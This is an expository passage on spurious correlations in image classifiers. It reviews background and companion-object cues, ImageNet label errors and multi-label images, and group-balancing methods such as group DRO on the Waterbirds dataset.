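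How a classifier computes its answer also affects how much it relies on the background. *How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?* (2026) examines classifiers built from image generators, which choose the label that lets the generator reconstruct the picture with the least error. The error is added up over all pixels, so a large background can make up most of the total. These classifiers lost 15 to 19 points in background tests, far more than a version of CLIP did. Outside ImageNet, *Evaluating Contextual Bias in CNN Image Classification* (2026) reports that convolutional networks classified patches that were mostly background better than chance in six of eight farming datasets.

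### Dumbbells with arms, pucks with players

A classifier can use a companion object as a cue, just as it can use a background. A well-known example comes from *Inceptionism*, a Google blog post by Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015). They started with random noise and repeatedly changed the pixels to raise a network's score for a chosen class, while keeping neighbouring pixels correlated as they are in photographs. The pictures for "dumbbell" showed dumbbells with muscular arms attached. *Inceptionism* suggests that the network may never have seen a dumbbell without an arm holding it.

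That explanation is plausible, but they did not check it against the training pictures. It also assumes more than it needs to, since gradient descent will give arms weight if they are merely more common with dumbbells than with other classes. The generated pictures are weak evidence that the network relied on arms, because a search for the highest possible score will include anything that raises it, even slightly. The network might still have recognised a dumbbell on a rack.

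Wagner and colleagues tested companion objects in real photographs. Their method, FGVis, multiplies the picture *x* by a mask *m* and fills the gaps with grey *r*:

$$e = m \cdot x + (1-m)\cdot r.$$

FGVis searches for a mask that lowers the probability of the original class while keeping the mask's values as close to 1 as possible. It includes a safeguard against artefacts. Without this safeguard, a related search could make four networks predict any chosen class for all 1,000 test pictures, but the safeguard cut its success rate to at most 0.2%.

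In photographs of hockey pucks and ping-pong balls, removing the puck or ball did not change the network's answer. FGVis also had to remove parts of the players and their sticks or bats to change it. The rest of the scene was therefore enough for the network to assign the label. This is stronger evidence than the dumbbells because it concerns what the network did with an actual photograph. However, Wagner and colleagues show only a few examples and do not say how common this is.

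Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2025), in *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, studied a newer architecture, the vision transformer. It can process a picture with some squares missing, so they removed each of the picture's 196 squares in turn, without grey filling, and recorded how much the probability of the right class fell. They then divided the largest fall outside the object's rectangle by the largest fall inside it. A ratio above 1 means the most influential square was outside. They compared three versions of the same architecture, one trained on labels and two trained first without labels, using the methods DINO and MAE.

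On the 26,317 pictures that all three versions classified correctly, the classes with the highest average ratios were always ping-pong ball, puck and space bar, with averages from 2.6 to 5.0. This agrees well with Wagner's examples, although the networks have little in common besides ImageNet. Overall reliance differed, with an average ratio of 0.35 for DINO, 0.64 for the version trained on labels and 0.68 for MAE. These results fit the weak form of the claim about data better than the strong one, because the data seems to have determined which classes had useful companion objects, while the training method affected how much the network used them.

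There are reasons to be cautious about the high ratios. A ping-pong ball may fill only one square, while any of nearly 200 others could have the largest effect. Kang and colleagues also point out that the marked rectangle may not contain everything relevant to the label. A photograph labelled "space bar" may look almost the same as one labelled "typewriter keyboard". The next section covers such overlaps.

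Covering an object can also mislead. *Rethinking Global Average Pooling* (2026) finds ImageNet classes whose backgrounds still trigger the label almost every time after the object is covered. In one photograph of a garden spider in its web, the network labelled the background "spider web" when the spider was visible, but "garden spider" when a mask covered it. The network also labelled the background "garden spider" when the researchers erased the spider and then covered the empty web. The mask itself therefore seems to have been a cue, at least in this photograph.

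### Yellow school buses

A classifier can rely too heavily on colour even when the colour belongs to the object itself. When Wagner and colleagues looked for the smallest part of a picture that preserved the network's answer, yellow dominated the results for school buses, while mostly edges remained for minivans. To test whether the network depended on colour, they swapped the red, green and blue values in ImageNet's validation pictures in two ways. On average across the two swaps, 8.3% of the 42 school buses that the network had classified correctly kept their label, compared with 83.3% of the 21 minivans. For 80 classes, the network misclassified at least 75% of the pictures it had previously got right.

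The contrast between the buses and minivans is convincing evidence that the network uses yellow, but the full list of classes is harder to interpret. Ten of the 19 most affected classes are dog breeds and seven are foods. Many breeds differ mainly in their coats, so colour may be one of the few cues that separate them. A network that only had to tell dogs from buses would need colour much less.

The least affected classes include zebras, electric fans, and two dog breeds with grey or white coats, the Weimaraner and the Sealyham terrier. A grey, white or black pixel has nearly equal red, green and blue values, so swapping these values barely changes it, whereas a yellow bus turns magenta or cyan. A zebra looks much the same after the swap, so an unchanged label doesn't show that the network ignores colour. The same is true of the minivans if many were silver or white. Jiang and colleagues'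 objection to comparing distortions that do unequal damage also applies here.

### Confident answers from scattered pixels

In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2021) looked for a minimal set of pixels that kept a network's confidence above a threshold. They hid pixels step by step, starting with those whose removal reduced confidence least. An ImageNet network needed an average of 9% of the pixels to stay 90% confident. In a picture of a pizza, those pixels lay mainly on the plate and the table. For a panda they included bamboo, and for a traffic light they were in the sky. Across 1,000 pictures, they were concentrated near the edges of the image, though the main object is usually near the centre.

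The results were even more extreme for CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten classes. Networks trained on whole pictures were nearly as accurate when 95% of the pixels were missing. Four people classifying 100 such pictures averaged 19.2% accuracy, compared with about 94% for people shown whole pictures. Carter and colleagues use the term "overinterpretation" for cases where a network answers confidently from pixels that contain nothing a person would recognise as evidence.

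To check whether the networks were just overconfident about strange inputs, Carter and colleagues trained new networks on only the surviving 5% of pixels and tested them on the surviving pixels of new pictures. Three architectures reached accuracies of 92.5%, 95.0% and 92.6%, compared with 92.5%, 95.2% and 93.7% when trained and tested on whole pictures. An ImageNet network trained on 10% of the pixels reached 71.4%. Carter and colleagues conclude that the patterns are real statistical signals in the datasets.

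This conclusion is probably right, but the high scores are weaker evidence for it than they seem. A network that already classified most of the pictures correctly had chosen which pixels to keep, in both the training and test pictures. The positions of those pixels may therefore reveal its answer, and the new networks could have learned to use them. Carter and colleagues' baseline is safer evidence because they kept a random 5% of the pixels, so no network's answer influenced the selection. New networks still reached 50% to 54% accuracy, about five times chance.

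The chosen pixels also differed between networks. One network classified its own 5% pixel subsets with 94.8% accuracy, but a second network with the same architecture and training data, and different random starting weights, classified them with only 25.8% accuracy. This is evidence against the claim that training data alone determines what a classifier relies on, although a network's response to a nearly blank picture may not show what it relies on in an ordinary one. Averaging several networks increased the number of pixels needed for a confident answer, which would be expected if each had learned somewhat different cues.

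### Models that answer questions about pictures

Vision-language models take a picture and a question and reply in words. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) looked for spurious cues in these models, starting with the 11,225 of 55,911 multiple-choice questions that OpenAI's GPT-4o had got wrong. GPT-4o, and then human reviewers, picked out mistakes that a misleading cue might explain, such as concluding that a person walking with ski poles is skiing. The researchers generated pictures with and without each suspected cue and kept a case if the cue lowered the accuracy of at least one of three models by 30 points or more.

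This left 124 spurious correlations. About a third (33.1%) were object co-occurrences, and 37.1% involved the most eye-catching thing in the picture. None of 15 models scored above 37.9% on the original questions, although random guessing would give 40.7%. They scored between 64% and 85% on ordinary questions from the same sources. GPT-4o's score of 15% means little because the researchers had selected questions that it got wrong. The other models' results are more informative because they show that its mistakes were widely shared. The scores date from early 2025, and all these models have since been superseded.

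Telling GPT-4o to watch for misleading features raised its score from 16% to 42%, while asking it to reason step by step raised the score only to 25%. Further training produced a larger gain in one small model, which trained on generated examples of some of the correlations and improved from 35.2% to 78.4% accuracy on others it had not seen.

*Causal-HalBench* (2025) studies a related mistake, in which a model reports an object that is absent but usually accompanies what the picture shows. All the mainstream models it tested were susceptible, to different degrees. Neither study could count how often the objects appeared together in the models' training data. The link to co-occurrence is therefore inferred from the kind of mistake, whereas in ImageNet-9 the researchers changed the training pictures themselves.

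### When context is good evidence

Using context is not always a fault. Xiao and colleagues note that people use backgrounds too, and may have to when an object is blurred or distorted. If players with sticks are chasing something across the ice, "puck" is a reasonable guess even when the puck is too small to see. The players are a spurious cue, but relying on them can improve accuracy.

How much a background should count depends on the other evidence. Suppose a background is eight times as common with insects as with dogs, and the animal's own features favour "dog" by 1,000 to 1. The combined evidence then favours "dog" by 125 to 1, so a classifier that answers "insect" has either given the background too much weight or extracted too little evidence from the animal. But if the animal's features favour "dog" by only 2 to 1, "insect" is the better answer in photographs like those in the training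 set. Even an ideal classifier for ordinary photographs would lose some accuracy on swapped backgrounds, because the usual frequencies no longer hold, so a drop in accuracy does not by itself prove that a classifier weighs the evidence wrongly.

Context stops being good evidence when the classifier is used in a place where those frequencies are different. A classifier that learned to recognise school buses from yellow ones would be unreliable in a country that paints them white. Context is also poor evidence when someone needs to know about the object itself. "Puck" may be an acceptable label for a photograph of a hockey game, but the presence of players doesn't establish that there is a puck on the ice. Yang and colleagues similarly describe their cues as often relevant but not generally reliable.

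It is uncertain how much performance a model loses when it stops relying on context. In ImageNet-9 the loss seems to have been about two points, judging by the networks trained on pasted pictures. The vision-language model that learned to resist misleading cues did 14% worse overall, and Yang and colleagues take this as a sign that models owe some of their ordinary performance to such shortcuts. They may be right, but the model had also trained on a narrow set of generated pictures, which could itself have lowered performance. Training it on the same number of generated pictures without misleading cues would help distinguish the two explanations.

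## ImageNet images with several objects, and classes that overlap

In a photograph of hockey players with a puck, only the puck has an ImageNet class. But many companion objects have their own class. A photograph of a desk may show a monitor, a keyboard and a mouse, and ImageNet has a class for each, but the dataset records only one of them. An image for which more than one of the dataset's labels is correct is called a *multi-label image*. To match the recorded label, a network has to choose among the correct ones, so anything that helps predict which one ImageNet recorded becomes a useful cue.

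### A search query and a yes or no

*ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes the yearly contest built on ImageNet, which began in 2010 and drew teams from more than fifty institutions. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2020) explains how the dataset's creators labelled more than a million pictures in 1,000 classes.

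ImageNet's creators took the classes from WordNet, a database that arranges English words by meaning. For each class, they searched for its synonyms on several search engines, sometimes adding the name of the broader class ("whippet dog" as well as "whippet") and sometimes using other languages. The query determined the label, so a picture found by searching for "whippet" was either labeled as a whippet or left out of the dataset.

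Paid workers then checked the results by reading a description of one class and ticking the pictures in a grid that contained the object. They were told to ignore clutter. A picture stayed in the dataset if a convincing majority ticked it. The workers never chose between labels and did not know what the other classes were. Asking untrained people to choose among 1,000 classes would have been infeasible, as Tsipras and colleagues found when designing their own study.

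With this process, the border between similar classes depends largely on what the search engines return. ImageNet has 24 kinds of terrier, but a worker who is asked whether a picture shows one of them has no reason to think of the others, and will probably accept a picture of the wrong breed. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues, 2020) gives the examples of a feather boa labelled "quill" and a school bus labelled "passenger car". Both labels look plausible to someone who doesn't know that ImageNet also has classes for feather boas and school buses.

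Whole classes can drift this way. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026) reports that the class "tiger cat" contains striped tabby cats, tigers, and small wild cats called oncillas. A network trained on ImageNet learns that mixture rather than the dictionary meaning of "tiger cat".

Tsipras and colleagues repeated the workers' check on 10,000 validation images, ten per class, and added other labels from the top five predictions of ten networks. For nearly 40% of the images, workers selected another label at least as often as ImageNet's. Workers accepted far fewer labels when they saw the candidates side by side and had to choose one for the main object.

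### Photographs with several right answers

In that second task, workers also picked one label for every distinct object. More than a fifth of the pictures (2,156) contained objects from at least two ImageNet classes. Networks with overall accuracies from 57% to 85% were all about 10 points less accurate on these pictures. The gap almost vanished when Tsipras and colleagues accepted the label of any object in the picture. The networks were therefore recognising objects about as well as usual, but were marked wrong for naming an object other than the one in the ImageNet label.

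For 650 of the 2,156 pictures, most workers chose a main object other than the one in ImageNet's label. Networks still gave these pictures the ImageNet label far more often than they would have by picking one of the objects at random, so they weren't simply naming the object people found most prominent. The pictures must contain some other cue to which object the search had been for.

Beyer and colleagues found the same thing with a different method. They collected new labels, known as ReaL, for the validation set and compared real networks with an imaginary classifier that picks at random from each image's correct labels. It would score only 29.9% on the "desktop computer" pictures, because 87% of them also contain a monitor and 78% a keyboard. Two of the best networks of the time scored 71.1%.

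Beyer and colleagues conclude that the networks had learned the biases of the labelling process. The result for desktop computers alone does not establish this, because a network that answered "desktop computer" for every image containing one would score 100% on that class but score lower on monitors. The better evidence is that the top networks beat the imaginary classifier across the 253 ambiguous classes, since favouring one label mostly moves accuracy from one class to another.

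One possible cue is the framing. A search for "monitor" may return pictures filled by a monitor, while a search for "desktop computer" returns the whole desk. This is only a guess, but cropping the desk pictures to the monitor would test it. If the guess is right, the framing is a spurious cue, because a monitor photographed from across the room still belongs to the class "monitor".

### The spiked helmet and the uniform

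Tsipras and colleagues' best-known example is the pickelhaube, a spiked helmet once worn by Prussian soldiers. ImageNet has separate classes for "pickelhaube" and "military uniform". People who look at the pickelhaube pictures often consider the uniform the main object, but networks still predict "pickelhaube". Tsipras and colleagues suggest that networks learn that uniforms are common in pictures labelled "pickelhaube", while pickelhaubes are rare in pictures labelled "military uniform". A network can then use the uniform as evidence for the label "pickelhaube".

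Suppose a uniform appears in 80% of pickelhaube pictures and 1% of crash helmet pictures. By the log-odds formula, seeing a uniform multiplies the odds of "pickelhaube" over "crash helmet" by 80. But nearly all pictures labelled "military uniform" show a uniform, so seeing one multiplies the odds of "pickelhaube" over "military uniform" by about 0.8, which is slight evidence against "pickelhaube". Whether a uniform is evidence for "pickelhaube" therefore depends on the *contrast class*, the class B in the question "why A rather than B?".

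The helmet determines which of the two labels is more likely. If it appears in every pickelhaube picture and in 2% of the uniform pictures, its presence multiplies the odds of "pickelhaube" by 50. If the classes are also the same size, the odds that a picture with both objects is labelled "pickelhaube" are 40 to 1.

So a network can do well on these pictures without relying on the uniform. It only has to find the helmet, which is the object the label refers to, and give it more weight than a person would when asked for the main object. Tsipras and colleagues infer their mechanism from accuracy, which would be the same whether or not the network relied on the uniform.

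Editing the photographs would tell the two apart. An experimenter could put the soldiers in plain clothes, keep the helmets, and record the logits for "pickelhaube" and "crash helmet". If the uniform counts as evidence for the pickelhaube, the gap between these logits should shrink. The experimenter could also remove the helmet and keep the uniform. A network that still predicted "pickelhaube" would be relying on the uniform or something else in the scene, such as the look of an old photograph.

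There is more direct evidence that networks sometimes infer an object from the objects around it. Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022), in *When does dough become a bagel?*, had five experts review all 676 apparent mistakes that a large vision transformer made on a set of validation pictures with multiple labels. The experts overturned about 44% of them, mostly because the network had been right. Judging by eye, they attributed 13.8% of the remaining mistakes to spurious cues. In one of these, the network answered "desktop computer" for a picture of a mouse, a desk and a monitor. No computer is visible, so the network cannot have been using the object itself.

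### Laptops, swimsuits and rifles

Other pairs of classes can apply to the same object. "Laptop computer" and "notebook computer" are two names for one thing, and the Wikipedia links the workers saw for them overlapped. "Maillot" and "maillot, tank suit" are both swimsuits, and an "assault rifle" is a kind of "rifle".

Tsipras and colleagues looked for pairs of classes where workers accepted both labels for pictures of either class. On some pairs, even the best networks scored below 40% and were barely better than chance at telling the two classes apart. Accuracy on these pairs had largely stopped improving, while it kept rising on the rest of ImageNet.

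There are two ways to end up at chance. The objects may look the same, in which case every cue is equally common in both classes and the log-odds stay at zero. Or they may look different, but the searches mixed them up. Suppose that a fraction *q* of the pictures under each label really show that class, and the rest show the other one. A network that recognises the objects perfectly will then agree with the label a fraction *q* of the time, and the best log-odds it can learn from the object are

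$$\log\frac{q}{1-q},$$

which is zero when *q* is one half. A better network cannot help in either case, because the labels contain nothing more for it to learn. Tsipras and colleagues think mixed-up searches are the likely cause.

The ReaL labels suggest that the cause differs between pairs. The supplement to *Unlocking ImageNet's Multi-Object Nature* (Chen, Harun and Kanan, 2026) lists how many pictures overlapping classes share. ReaL labels 157 pictures "laptop" and 151 "notebook", and 135 of them have both labels. The two maillot classes share 87 pictures, out of 106 and 119. The two rifle classes share only 14, out of 85 for "assault rifle" and 58 for "rifle". ReaL's raters saw the candidate labels together, and it seems this comparison let them separate most of the rifles. The searches may therefore be the cause for the rifles, whereas there is no real difference between the "laptop"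 and "notebook" classes.

Classes for a part and its whole also overlap. In ReaL, 42% of the "space bar" pictures are also labelled "typewriter keyboard". Kang and colleagues found that the most influential square in pictures of space bars often lay outside the marked object. Some of those squares were probably on the rest of the keyboard, because a space bar is rarely pictured without it.

Networks did well on other pairs that the workers could not tell apart. Tsipras and colleagues suggest that the search engines had returned mostly the right pictures for these pairs, so the labels were informative even though the workers' check added little. A network can exploit such labels in two quite different ways.

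A network that distinguishes similar classes may have learned a real difference between the objects. Tsipras and colleagues report that people confuse similar classes, particularly dog breeds, more than networks do. A network trained on many photographs of each breed may well have learned details of coat or ear that an untrained worker doesn't know.

But the network may also have learned a difference between the photographs. If one query returned mostly shop pictures on a white background and the other mostly holiday photos, a network could tell the two classes apart even if the objects were identical. High validation accuracy does not show which difference the network learned, because the validation pictures came from the same kind of search. Testing it on photographs of both classes from a single new source would be more informative. Its accuracy should fall there if it had learned differences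 between the search results rather than between the breeds.

### The state of the labels in 2026

In 2026, Volkov and colleagues published ReImageNet, a new set of labels for all 50,000 validation pictures. They trained seven annotators, who studied related classes together, rewrote definitions to fit what the photographs showed, and drew a box around each object. To identify one snake, they traced the photograph to a wildlife biologist in Utah and changed the label from "Saharan horned viper" to "sidewinder", a species that looks nearly identical.

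The study found that about 12% of the original labels are wrong, 33.3% of the pictures fit more than one label, and 3.8% contain no object from any ImageNet class. The 12% seems to include the 3.8%, judging by the study's counts.

The table shows how the new labels changed measured accuracy, in per cent. It excludes pictures with no ImageNet object. GPT-5.4 and Qwen3-VL are multimodal language models, which answer in words. SigLIP 2 learned from captioned pictures, while EfficientNetV2 and EVA-02 are supervised classifiers trained on ImageNet's own labels. The last column covers the 2,763 pictures whose single correct label differs from the original one.

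| Model | Original labels | New labels | Single-label pictures with a wrong original label |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 72.5 | 77.6 | 46.1 |
| Qwen3-VL | 71.0 | 77.0 | 45.7 |
| SigLIP 2 (largest version) | 86.7 | 89.0 | 42.6 |
| EfficientNetV2 | 87.1 | 88.2 | 36.7 |
| EVA-02 | 91.3 | 91.4 | 35.6 |

The new labels accept any correct answer, so every model's score should rise. The multimodal models gained five to six points, but supervised models gained at most 1.2 and EVA-02 almost nothing. EVA-02 must have lost nearly as many points on some images as it gained on others, as we would expect if some of its original score came from reproducing ImageNet's errors.

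The published figures are detailed enough to check this. EVA-02 agreed with the original label on about 43,940 of the 48,114 pictures in the comparison. At most 42,570 of these agreements can come from pictures whose original label is correct, so at least 1,370 must come from the 4,150 pictures whose original label is wrong. EVA-02 therefore gave the same wrong answer as ImageNet on at least about a third of the wrongly labelled pictures, roughly as often as it gave a right answer.

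With 1,000 labels to choose from, the shared errors are far too frequent to be coincidence. Some are probably confusions that anyone might make, such as the one between the two snakes. But EVA-02 is about 14 points more accurate than GPT-5.4 overall and 10 points less accurate on the pictures in the last column, so learned labelling habits probably cause a good part of the shared errors.

The annotators saw suggestions from models, and in a later round these came from multimodal models, which may have biased some labels in those models' favour. This can't explain the whole pattern, because Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, had already found it in a partial relabelling of 625 classes, apparently before the multimodal suggestions were introduced. In that relabelling, GPT-4o gained 6.0 points and EVA-02 lost 0.1.

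Label errors are especially common in collections of difficult pictures. About half of the 10,980 pictures in one such collection, ImageNet-Hard, come from ImageNet. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) compared that half with ReImageNet and found no correct label for 32% of the pictures that could be checked. Anyone who studies a network's failures to find spurious cues will come across many apparent failures that are due to wrong labels.

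### Why counts of multi-label images disagree

Estimates of the share of multi-label images in the validation set range from 11% to 38%. Much of the disagreement comes from which images people examined. When Beyer and colleagues made the ReaL labels, they skipped 25,111 images because six networks agreed with the original label. The multi-label images in ReaL make up 14.9% of the whole validation set but about 30% of the images that people examined. Chen and colleagues reviewed a sample and estimate that ReaL is missing at least one correct label for 12.3% of the validation set. The lowest figure, 11.0%, comes from a study of label errors that covered only 5,440 images.

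The figures also depend on which classes are included. The highest, 37.9%, is from Kisel and colleagues, who left out most of the wild animals. A bird on a branch usually has fewer ImageNet objects around it than a saucepan in a kitchen, so leaving out such animals probably raises the average.

Researchers also count labels differently. Tsipras and colleagues asked for one label per object, so a lone laptop counts once. ReaL allows both "laptop" and "notebook" for the same object. ReImageNet treats those two as the same class but automatically adds broader classes, so a picture of a single agaric, a kind of mushroom, is also labelled "mushroom" and counts as multi-label.

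The remaining difference is how closely annotators look at each image. Volkov and colleagues first asked annotators to label every visible object, but the result depended on how long each annotator spent zooming in on objects a few dozen pixels wide. They switched to labeling objects that stand out at first sight, but still attribute their high figure to the original approach. One third is therefore a reasonable estimate under one set of rules, and stricter rules about what counts as a second label would give a lower estimate for the same photographs.

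### Training on more than one label

Correcting the validation labels changes a network's score but not the network itself. Changing the network requires correcting the labels of the 1.28 million training pictures, which are too many to relabel by hand. In an early attempt in 2020, Beyer and colleagues removed the roughly 10% of training pictures whose label didn't match a strong network's prediction. They then trained a 50-layer network to give a separate yes or no for each class, so that the class probabilities no longer had to add up to one. After 900 passes through the data, it scored 84.1% on the ReaL labels, compared with 81.6% for ordinary training. With ordinary training, going from 90 to 900 passes lowered the score by 0.9 points, perhaps because the network learned the labels' quirks during the extra passes. *Re-labeling ImageNet* (2021) went further and used a strong classifier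 to label each region of every training picture, which also improved accuracy.

Chen and colleagues produced explicit lists of labels in 2026, again without human annotators. A vision transformer trained without labels proposed regions likely to contain an object. They trained a small classifier only on the regions that clearly matched the picture's original label, to make it less likely to predict the label from the background. When they applied the classifier to all the regions, it found two or more classes in 20.5% of the training pictures.

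Networks trained on these lists improved more on ReaL than on the original labels. A 50-layer convolutional network rose from 84.1% to 85.6% on ReaL and from 78.2% to 78.7% on the original labels. A large vision transformer gained 0.7 points on ReaL and lost 0.3 on the original labels. That loss is small, and the baseline transformer came from an earlier project, but one would expect a loss from a network that is no longer trained to predict which correct label ImageNet chose. The networks also adapted better to other datasets with several labels per picture, gaining up to 4.2 points on COCO.

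When a picture of a soldier in a pickelhaube has only the label "pickelhaube", training treats it as a picture without a uniform. The network gives "military uniform" some probability because the uniform is visible, and according to the slope formula, gradient descent then lowers the weights that led it to do so. If the picture also has the label "military uniform", gradient descent raises those weights instead.

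Even with complete labels, uniforms are just as common in photographs of pickelhaubes, so a network that makes a separate yes-or-no prediction for each class can still use a uniform as a cue for the spiked helmet. Complete labels stop penalising the network for predicting the uniform, but breaking the link between uniform and helmet would take different photographs, such as pickelhaubes on museum shelves. Chen and colleagues' results are about accuracy, so it remains open whether their networks rely on companion objects any less than before.

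## Waterbirds: how class and group balance change what is used

Researchers study how much exceptions such as a spiked helmet on a museum shelf help, and what to do when there are few, by using datasets in which they control the exceptions. The most widely used is Waterbirds, from *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* by Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019).

The Waterbirds dataset consists of birds cut out of photographs and pasted onto pictures of water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). A classifier has to tell waterbirds (seabirds and waterfowl) from landbirds (all other species). In the training set, 95% of the birds of each type have a matching background.

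### What the background is worth

A *group* is the set of training images that share both a class and a cue, such as waterbirds on land. Waterbirds has four groups. (Two of the later papers discussed below list these counts with the bird types swapped.)

| | Land background | Water background | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds | 3,498 | 184 | 3,682 |
| Waterbirds | 56 | 1,057 | 1,113 |

A rule that looks only at the background gets 4,555 of the 4,795 pictures right, or 95.0%. Always answering "landbird" gets 76.8%.

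By the log-odds formula, either background multiplies the odds of the matching bird by about 19. Landbirds also outnumber waterbirds 3.3 to 1, so the odds that a bird on land is a landbird are 62 to 1, while the odds that a bird on water is a waterbird are only 5.7 to 1. The class balance and the planted background both favor the wrong answer for the 56 pictures of waterbirds on land. To classify one of them correctly, even an ideal classifier needs evidence from the bird itself that outweighs odds of 62 to 1.

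Those pictures also have little influence on training, because they make up 1.2% of the training set. If a network gives the right class a probability of only 1% on each of them, the loss on each picture is −log 0.01, or 4.6, which adds 0.054 to the average loss. The network could reduce the average loss by about the same amount by raising its confidence on the landbirds in forests from 93% to 100%.

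In the validation and test sets, each type of bird is split evenly between land and water backgrounds. Researchers report *worst-group accuracy*, the accuracy on the group where the classifier does worst, alongside an average that usually weights the groups by their share of the training set. A classifier could misclassify every waterbird on land and still have a weighted average of 98.8%.

### Ordinary training

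Sagawa and colleagues trained a 50-layer convolutional network, pretrained on ImageNet, for 300 passes through Waterbirds. It then classified every training picture correctly, including all 56 waterbirds on land. On new pictures, its average accuracy was 97.3%, but its worst-group accuracy was 60.0%. It had probably memorised many of the exceptions and learned too little from them about waterbirds in general.

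*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) reports the same pattern. Networks often reached perfect training accuracy on small groups but did poorly on the same groups at test time. The networks relied almost exclusively on the planted cue when it was simple, such as background brightness.

The result also depends heavily on the training settings. With a much stronger penalty on large weights, which prevents memorising, worst-group accuracy fell to 21.3% while the average stayed at 95.7%. After a single pass through the data, worst-group accuracy was 6.7% and the average was 93.8%, close to what the background-only rule would score. *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) reports a worst-group accuracy of 85.5% with ordinary training and the same architecture, using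 the best of 50 random combinations of settings, as judged by worst-group accuracy on the validation set.

These networks had the same pictures, labels and architecture, and all started from ImageNet weights, yet they handled a misleading background very differently. This is strong evidence against the strong form of the claim that training data determines what a classifier relies on. A worst-group figure for "ordinary training" is also hard to interpret without the settings. Idrissi's 85.5% required choosing settings with group labels on the validation pictures. When the researchers chose settings by average accuracy instead, ordinary training lost an average of 15.6 points of worst-group accuracy across four datasets.

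### Three ways to change the loss

Let $L_g$ be the average loss within group *g*. Ordinary training minimises the average over all pictures, which weights each group by its size:

$$L = 0.730\,L_{\text{landbird, land}} + 0.038\,L_{\text{landbird, water}} + 0.012\,L_{\text{waterbird, land}} + 0.220\,L_{\text{waterbird, water}}.$$

Group reweighting multiplies each picture's loss by the inverse of its group's share, so that the average losses of the four groups count equally. Each picture of a waterbird on land then counts 62 times as much as a picture of a landbird on land. In practice, the training program does this by drawing pictures from each group equally often.

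If a network still gives each class a probability of one half, the slope for the weight from a water-detecting unit to "waterbird" is (1,057 + 184)/2 − 1,057, or −436.5, so ordinary training raises the weight. After group reweighting, water appears equally often with both kinds of bird, so the slope is zero.

Subsampling reaches the same balance by discarding pictures at random until every group has 56. That leaves 224 pictures, less than 5% of the training set. The slope is again zero, but the network has much less data to learn from. However, it is less likely to memorise particular pictures, because it doesn't see some 62 times as often as others.

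Group-robust training, or group DRO, minimises the largest of the four group losses:

$$\min_\theta \max_g L_g(\theta),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the network's weights. The program gives each group a share of influence. At each step it takes a picture, increases the share of that picture's group by more the higher the loss is, and rescales the shares to add up to one. It then adjusts the network to lower the loss on the picture, with a step proportional to the group's share. Groups that the network finds hard come to dominate training, whatever their size.

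Reweighting and group-robust training can do little once a network has memorised the training set, because every group's loss is then close to zero. With standard settings, group-robust training raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds only from 60.0% to 76.9%, and it made no difference on CelebA, a set of celebrity faces to be classified as blond or not. With the stronger penalty on large weights, group-robust training reached 84.6% on Waterbirds, compared with 21.3% for ordinary training.

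Small groups still had a larger gap between training and test accuracy. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where $n_g$ is the group's size and *C* is a constant chosen on the validation set. This put more emphasis on fitting the small groups and raised worst-group accuracy to 90.5%. The next table shows each method's results in per cent after a wider search for good settings.

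| Training on Waterbirds | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.0 | 63.7 |
| Group reweighting | 95.1 | 88.0 |
| Group-robust | 93.5 | 91.4 |

The average falls because the background is still a useful cue on pictures in the training proportions.

Sagawa and colleagues also asked whether training with fixed group weights could match group-robust training. They proved that suitable weights exist when the loss is convex, meaning roughly that it has a single valley. A neural network's loss isn't convex, and they gave a counterexample for non-convex losses. It has two data points, and a compromise setting keeps the loss on both at or below 0.6. Every weighted average of the two losses is lowest at a setting that suits one point and gives the other a loss of 1.0, so no choice of weights leads to the compromise.

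### Class balance and group balance

Developers often know the class of every training picture but not its group, so they can balance only the classes. In Waterbirds, this would mean counting each waterbird 3.3 times as much as each landbird. The odds that a bird on land is a landbird then fall from 62:1 to 19:1, which makes waterbirds on land easier to classify correctly. But the odds that a bird on water is a waterbird rise from 5.7:1 to 19:1, which makes landbirds on water harder to classify correctly. Class balancing removes the class-frequency term from the log-odds but doesn't change the background term.

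Idrissi and colleagues compared both kinds of balancing. In CelebA, the spurious cue is gender, and the smallest group is the 1,387 blond men among 162,770 faces. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent.

| Training | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 85.5 | 79.7 |
| Classes reweighted | 86.1 | 82.9 |
| Classes subsampled | 82.4 | 79.9 |
| Groups reweighted | 87.6 | 84.3 |
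| Groups subsampled | 89.1 | 85.6 |
| Group-robust | 87.1 | 86.9 |

Repeated runs of the same method differed by up to several points, so the order of neighbouring rows means little. But balancing groups did better than balancing classes on both datasets, and the simple methods roughly matched group-robust training.

*The Group Robustness is in the Details* (LaBonte, Hill and colleagues, 2024) explains why subsampling the classes lowered accuracy on Waterbirds. Cutting the landbirds to the number of waterbirds removes about 70% of them at random, which leaves about 56 of the 184 exceptions, the landbirds on water. In CelebA, the exceptions are blond men, who belong to the smaller class, so subsampling keeps all of them and raises their share of the training set from 0.9% to 2.9%. Subsampling can therefore help or harm, depending on which class contains the exceptions, and a developer without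 group labels may not know which case applies.

Keeping all the pictures and drawing the rare class more often can fail in a different way when networks train for a long time. LaBonte and colleagues found that worst-group accuracy on CelebA first rose and then collapsed. They think the networks overfitted to the few exceptions in the rare class, which they saw repeatedly. Stopping early seemed to prevent this, and so did combining the two methods. For the combination, they discarded part of the larger class and drew the smaller class more often to make up the difference. On Waterbirds, this reached 81.1% and beat either method alone.

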